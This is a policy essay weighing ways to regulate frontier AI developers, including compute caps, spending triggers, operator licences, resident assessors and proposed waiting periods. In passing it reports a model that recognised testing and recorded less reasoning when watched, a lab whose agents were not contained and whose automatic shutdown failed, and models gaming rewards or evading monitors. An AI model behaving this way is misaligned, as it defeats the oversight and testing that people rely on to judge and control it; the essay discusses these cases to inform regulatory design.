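If compute largely determines what a model can do, a regulator can anticipate danger from the number of chips a company buys or rents. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can track the resources used in initial training and use scaling laws, the regular relationship between compute and performance, to predict roughly how capable the next model will be and prepare before it exists.

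Under a reporting duty, the developer would estimate a run's total operations before it began and notify the regulator if the total exceeded the threshold. The company renting out the chips could also report the developer's usage, so officials could compare the two figures. A cap would work the same way, except that training above the limit would be illegal and the regulator could order the data center to stop the run. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested an international version, with an inspectorate like the IAEA that would track compute and energy use. Projects below a high threshold would need no license or audit.

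Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed cap on training compute. Suppose that frontier training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and that better methods add the equivalent of another tenfold, for a combined 50-fold increase. The cap removes only the fivefold growth. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, progress continues at log 10 / log 50, or about 59% of its previous speed. If methods improve only twofold a year, progress continues at about 30% of its previous speed. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because some methods help mainly at large scale.

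To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to keep lowering the compute cap. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 after four years. One machine with eight H100s could do that much computation in about six weeks, so inspectors would have to watch university departments as well as gigawatt data centers.

Somebody also has to decide which operations count toward the compute total. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it should include the compute used to generate synthetic data, training runs that fail and restart, or learning that continues after release. They also describe a harder case, in which a model above the threshold discovers a better design and the developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold. Each question has several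 reasonable answers, and developers will prefer the ones that keep their totals low. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work if the rules ignored discarded branches and repeated computations. It supports counting data preparation and the teacher models used for distillation.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. Lowering the threshold to that level would make it useful again, but if methods improve tenfold a year, it would offset only one year of improvement.

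### If building skill decides

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale, and Ball had joined the White House science office by the time their paper came out. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

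Regulating companies based on their research budgets has several advantages over a compute threshold. A company's research budget changes more slowly than its training methods, and legislators find it easier to understand. The law can also cover risks that don't come from a single model, such as a stolen algorithmic secret or a saboteur on the staff. It doesn't have to define when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company can report regularly on everything it is training and using.

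A developer could try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply convincingly that American courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms.

A more basic limitation of the spending trigger is that it still measures resources. It would cover a small, efficient model from a rich company, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, but would probably miss smaller developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach won't be enough if dangerous capabilities spread beyond the largest companies, and say they have no very good answer for the rest. They suggest spending heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

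Anthropic's June framework combines the two kinds of trigger. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says it would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded lab with nothing to sell, which the state laws mostly miss, but the framework would still not cover a small team.

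Only a rule triggered by what a model can do would reliably cover a skilled small team. But a developer may not know what its model can do until training is well under way, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such a rule gives developers an incentive not to find out. The government would need to run its own tests and know which small teams to test.

A government could also restrict skill directly, by controlling whom researchers work for or what they publish. Barnett's finding that many innovations needed very little compute suggests that nothing milder would slow the invention of new methods much. The costs would be severe:

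- Officials would have to say which methods were too dangerous to share, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that describing an algorithmic secret in a law could reveal it to a foreign rival.
- Secrecy would stop outside researchers from checking safety claims. It would also protect each laboratory's private lead, and in Gan's model the chance of such a lead is what makes laboratories race.
- Researchers who objected could leave the country much more easily than a data center could.

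A narrower rule would require large developers to protect their unpublished methods from theft. It would burden them less because they already have good commercial reasons to do this, and it wouldn't stop anyone else from doing research.

### If safety skill decides

A regulator that cares about safety skill has to assess how good a developer is at safety, which it can't judge from the developer's chips or spending. Just before publishing its own plan in August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation observed in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal required a developer's precautions to be adequate. California, for example, can't fine a company for writing a bad safety framework.

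Testing each model before release would be simpler than judging the developer, but the tests are becoming less reliable. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez writes that when outside testers examined OpenAI's Astra, the model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. When tests are inconclusive, the public depends more on the developer's judgment.

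Nuclear regulation is one model for testing competence. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this model without endorsing it for AI, noting that plants need site-specific operating licenses, continuous inspection, security clearances and formal training for their operators. An AI operator's license could require the people in charge of training runs to pass an examination, and the company to pass unannounced drills. Inspectors might release a harmless test agent and measure how long the company took to notice and stop it. OpenAI might have failed such a drill in September, when its monitoring worked but its automatic shutdown didn't.

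Officials can test containment with a drill, but nobody knows how to test how well a team can foresee what its next model will do. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, oppose a licensing system that would approve only AI already proven safe. They think strictly requiring proof would prohibit very powerful AI for the foreseeable future, and that governments have been terrible at predicting technology. They want governments to spend almost without limit on expert staff, secure testing and flexible legal powers, because these take years to build. Their case against requiring proof of safety now is strong, but it is much weaker against a license that requires only skills officials can already check.

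ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Under licensing with written criteria, developers would at least know what they had to do.

A law could instead require a safety case, in which the developer argues that its system is safe. The developer has to state its assumptions, which exposes some kinds of ignorance. OpenAI's September case assumed that the agents couldn't reach the internet, and a reviewer trying to break that assumption might have found the weakness first. Sam Altman wants laboratories to agree on how to evaluate and attack one another's safety cases, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. However, reviewers need as much skill as the writers, and a company could hire people to write a persuasive case that its own engineers don't understand. Zvi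 Mowshowitz has a similar worry about compulsory risk reports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling developer would find hard to game.

Whistleblower protection is cheap and helps when employees understand a danger that their managers ignore, as some of Volkswagen's engineers said they did. It doesn't help if nobody at the laboratory has noticed the danger.

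Private bodies might certify competence if the government can't. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes an earlier proposal by Ball under which the federal government would license several private organizations to set standards for developers. These organizations could hire specialists a government agency couldn't afford. But developers would choose which organization to use, so the government would have to revoke the license of any that attracted developers by being lenient.

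### Assessors inside the laboratory

Resident assessors can watch a team work instead of just reading its documents. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company follows its stated practices, and examine both training methods and finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that they would monitor how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute.

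METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of this kind of access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, though readers have to take them largely on trust because they can't see most of the best evidence. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to it didn't remove the uncertainty.

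Assessors from four outside groups have access at OpenAI that critics consider much narrower than an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks both companies are doing something good but haven't fully kept the promise, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

Amodei and his colleagues compare these assessors to bank examiners, but examiners work for the government, and banks can't censor what examiners report to it. A law could give AI assessors the same independence by requiring that the full report go to a regulator and only the redacted version to the public, though someone would still need the power to act on what the assessors found.

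### Amodei's law and the waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for legislation. It would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes its five parts:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
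- Every company would have to admit resident assessors.
- A much more capable new model could not help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- The agency would set capability thresholds that companies could not cross without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these to caps on compute but proposes no values.

The plan assumes that safety skill can catch up if developers have more time, and that officials can recognize when it has. It also treats AI-driven research as the most urgent danger. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto explained why in Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), saying that Claude led almost none of the work of building a new model at the start of 2026, but 3% in March and 26% in August.

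The waiting period would delay research by less than its full length, because staff could keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster. In 90 days the laboratory does 90 days' worth of work at the old pace, when it could have done 108. At the new pace, it could make up the difference in 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 45 days. So the delay would be short while AI improves slowly and much longer if AI research starts to accelerate uncontrollably. That is a good feature, and it fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

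The wait would be hard to enforce from outside. Anthropic already observes a voluntary 14-day version, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work counts as safety research and that no outsider can check. Sellitto accepts that a longer legal wait would need verification. Resident assessors could provide it, so they matter more to the plan than they first appear to.

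Anthropic has delayed initial training of its next model from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that waited 90 days on its own could lose its lead.

### Altman and Brockman's agreed limits

OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Greg Brockman, published a different proposal the same day. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether a developer could reliably monitor its model's behavior. Developers would measure progress toward that limit partly by perplexity,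 the measure Jakub Pachocki favors.

The proposal assumes that every leading developer will join and that they can agree on a measurement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't explained who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. The White House Accord illustrates the enforcement problem, because President Trump called it "morally binding", not legally enforceable.

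On 4 December Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in response to Pachocki's November essay, which proposed limits based on perplexity. Kaplan praised OpenAI for releasing its figures and published Anthropic's own, but he argued that pretraining loss is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is closely related to perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

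| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Mowshowitz similarly notes that OpenAI's figure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on that figure would have missed nearly all the progress in that time.

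Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, and thinks a limit could push them toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score. In Anthropic's tests, models with more initial training behaved slightly better. Automated misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that Anthropic's models have also become better at recognizing tests.

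Perplexity is inadequate as the only measure because of these objections, but OpenAI had proposed using it alongside other evaluations, and Pachocki acknowledges that it misses gains from reasoning. Kaplan would add benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, measurements of AI-driven research, auditors based at the company, and a delay before internal use. A developer would find it harder to game all of these at once than to game perplexity alone.

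### Pacing and halting by governments

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The request is based on the assumptions that competition prevents companies from slowing down alone and that governments can't yet verify an agreement to slow down together. Developing these tools is easier to accept than a limit, but it leaves the pace unchanged for now.

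*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, turns the request into a more detailed plan. It would define thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies that cross one incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing down is worth the downsides, so they want any policy to have small downsides or clear benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. They also want it to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious laboratories.

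The international halt Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 goes furthest. It assumes that compute matters enough for chip inspections to work, and that the major powers will accept them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a domestic ban on superintelligent AI, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* contrasts with Amodei's plan. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build such AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it can be safe. Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that excludes them, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that includes everyone. Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance of a treaty in the near future.

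### Two hypothetical developers

Suppose a rich laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research, trains models with 5×10^26 FLOP and regularly fails to contain its agents. A small team of 150 people spends $200 million and has little revenue. It trains models with 5×10^24 FLOP, which takes 2,000 rented H100s about 12 weeks, and its results are a few months behind the frontier. Nobody outside knows how careful it is. Each proposal would affect them differently:

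| Rule | Rich laboratory | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training at 10^25 FLOP | Must make its largest run 50 times smaller | Unaffected |
| Disclosure above $1 billion in research spending | Must report, but hardly slows down | Exempt |
| Operator's license with the same trigger | Stops until it passes | Exempt |
| Amodei's law | Must wait, and regulators can stop it | Exempt unless it counts as a frontier company |
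| Altman and Brockman's limits | Slows down only if it joins and keeps its word | The same |
| Thresholds for automated research | Slows down or changes what it studies | Probably below them |
| International halt | Stops | Stops if inspectors track clusters of 2,000 chips |

The employees' letter isn't in the table because it would not restrict either developer until governments had built the tools.

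The license most directly addresses what is wrong with the rich laboratory. Amodei's law could do the same if the agency were competent enough to refuse permission. The cap slows the laboratory without making it more careful. Although the cap is designed for a world where compute decides, it could make skill at building models matter more, because it brings the two developers' training runs much closer in size.

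Almost every domestic rule exempts small teams. If compute decides who leads, the exemption does little harm, because a small team will fall behind as training runs grow. If skill at building models decides, a small team may keep up or take the lead, and the exemption is a serious gap. It would also affect the rich laboratory, because in the two-team race the leader could increase safety without losing its position only when the follower also had to meet the legal minimum.

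Thresholds for automated research have a smaller gap than the others. When AI does the research, the amount of labor depends on the number of chips, and 2,000 H100s can run far fewer automated researchers than a million can. The small team would need much more efficient models to make up the difference.

The rich laboratory can't easily escape regulation by moving abroad. It depends on equipment that draws gigawatts of power, and a law could apply to it based on where it has its headquarters or whether it sells to American customers. The small team could move its staff in a few weeks and rent chips in another country. The American limit on renting chips abroad wouldn't stop it unless it was based in China or another restricted country.

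Even if it moved, though, the small team would still depend on the leaders. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. It estimates that if American laboratories held back releases for six more months, Chinese ones would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The same would apply to any team that keeps up by copying. But delaying releases doesn't by itself slow the rich laboratory's own research.

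### The regulatory-capture objection

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, criticizes Amodei for explaining how to control AI but not how to control the officials with power over it. Le Pogam also argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep others out.

The second complaint is only partly fair, because Amodei's law would exempt small companies. A startup would face the costs only once it became a frontier developer, though it would then have to follow rules its larger rivals had helped to write.

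There is better evidence that incumbents would try to weaken the rules that apply to themselves. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses the criticism that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Yet Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. In November Amodei said states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's support for a lower compute threshold, which it expects to affect its own models most, also suggests that it isn't acting only out of self-interest.

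Lawfare answers the capture objection by arguing that every form of regulation risks capture and that careful design can limit it. It proposes a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise the organization, and developers could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. The organization would bring scarce expertise into regulation, but with only five very large developers, its members could easily dominate it unless the supervising agency had its own experts.

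The risk of regulatory capture is also higher when officials judge a laboratory's competence than when they count its chips. Judging competence involves much more discretion, so a company gains more by influencing the official, who may also hope to work there one day. If safety skill decides the outcome, the public therefore needs the kind of regulation that is easier to capture.
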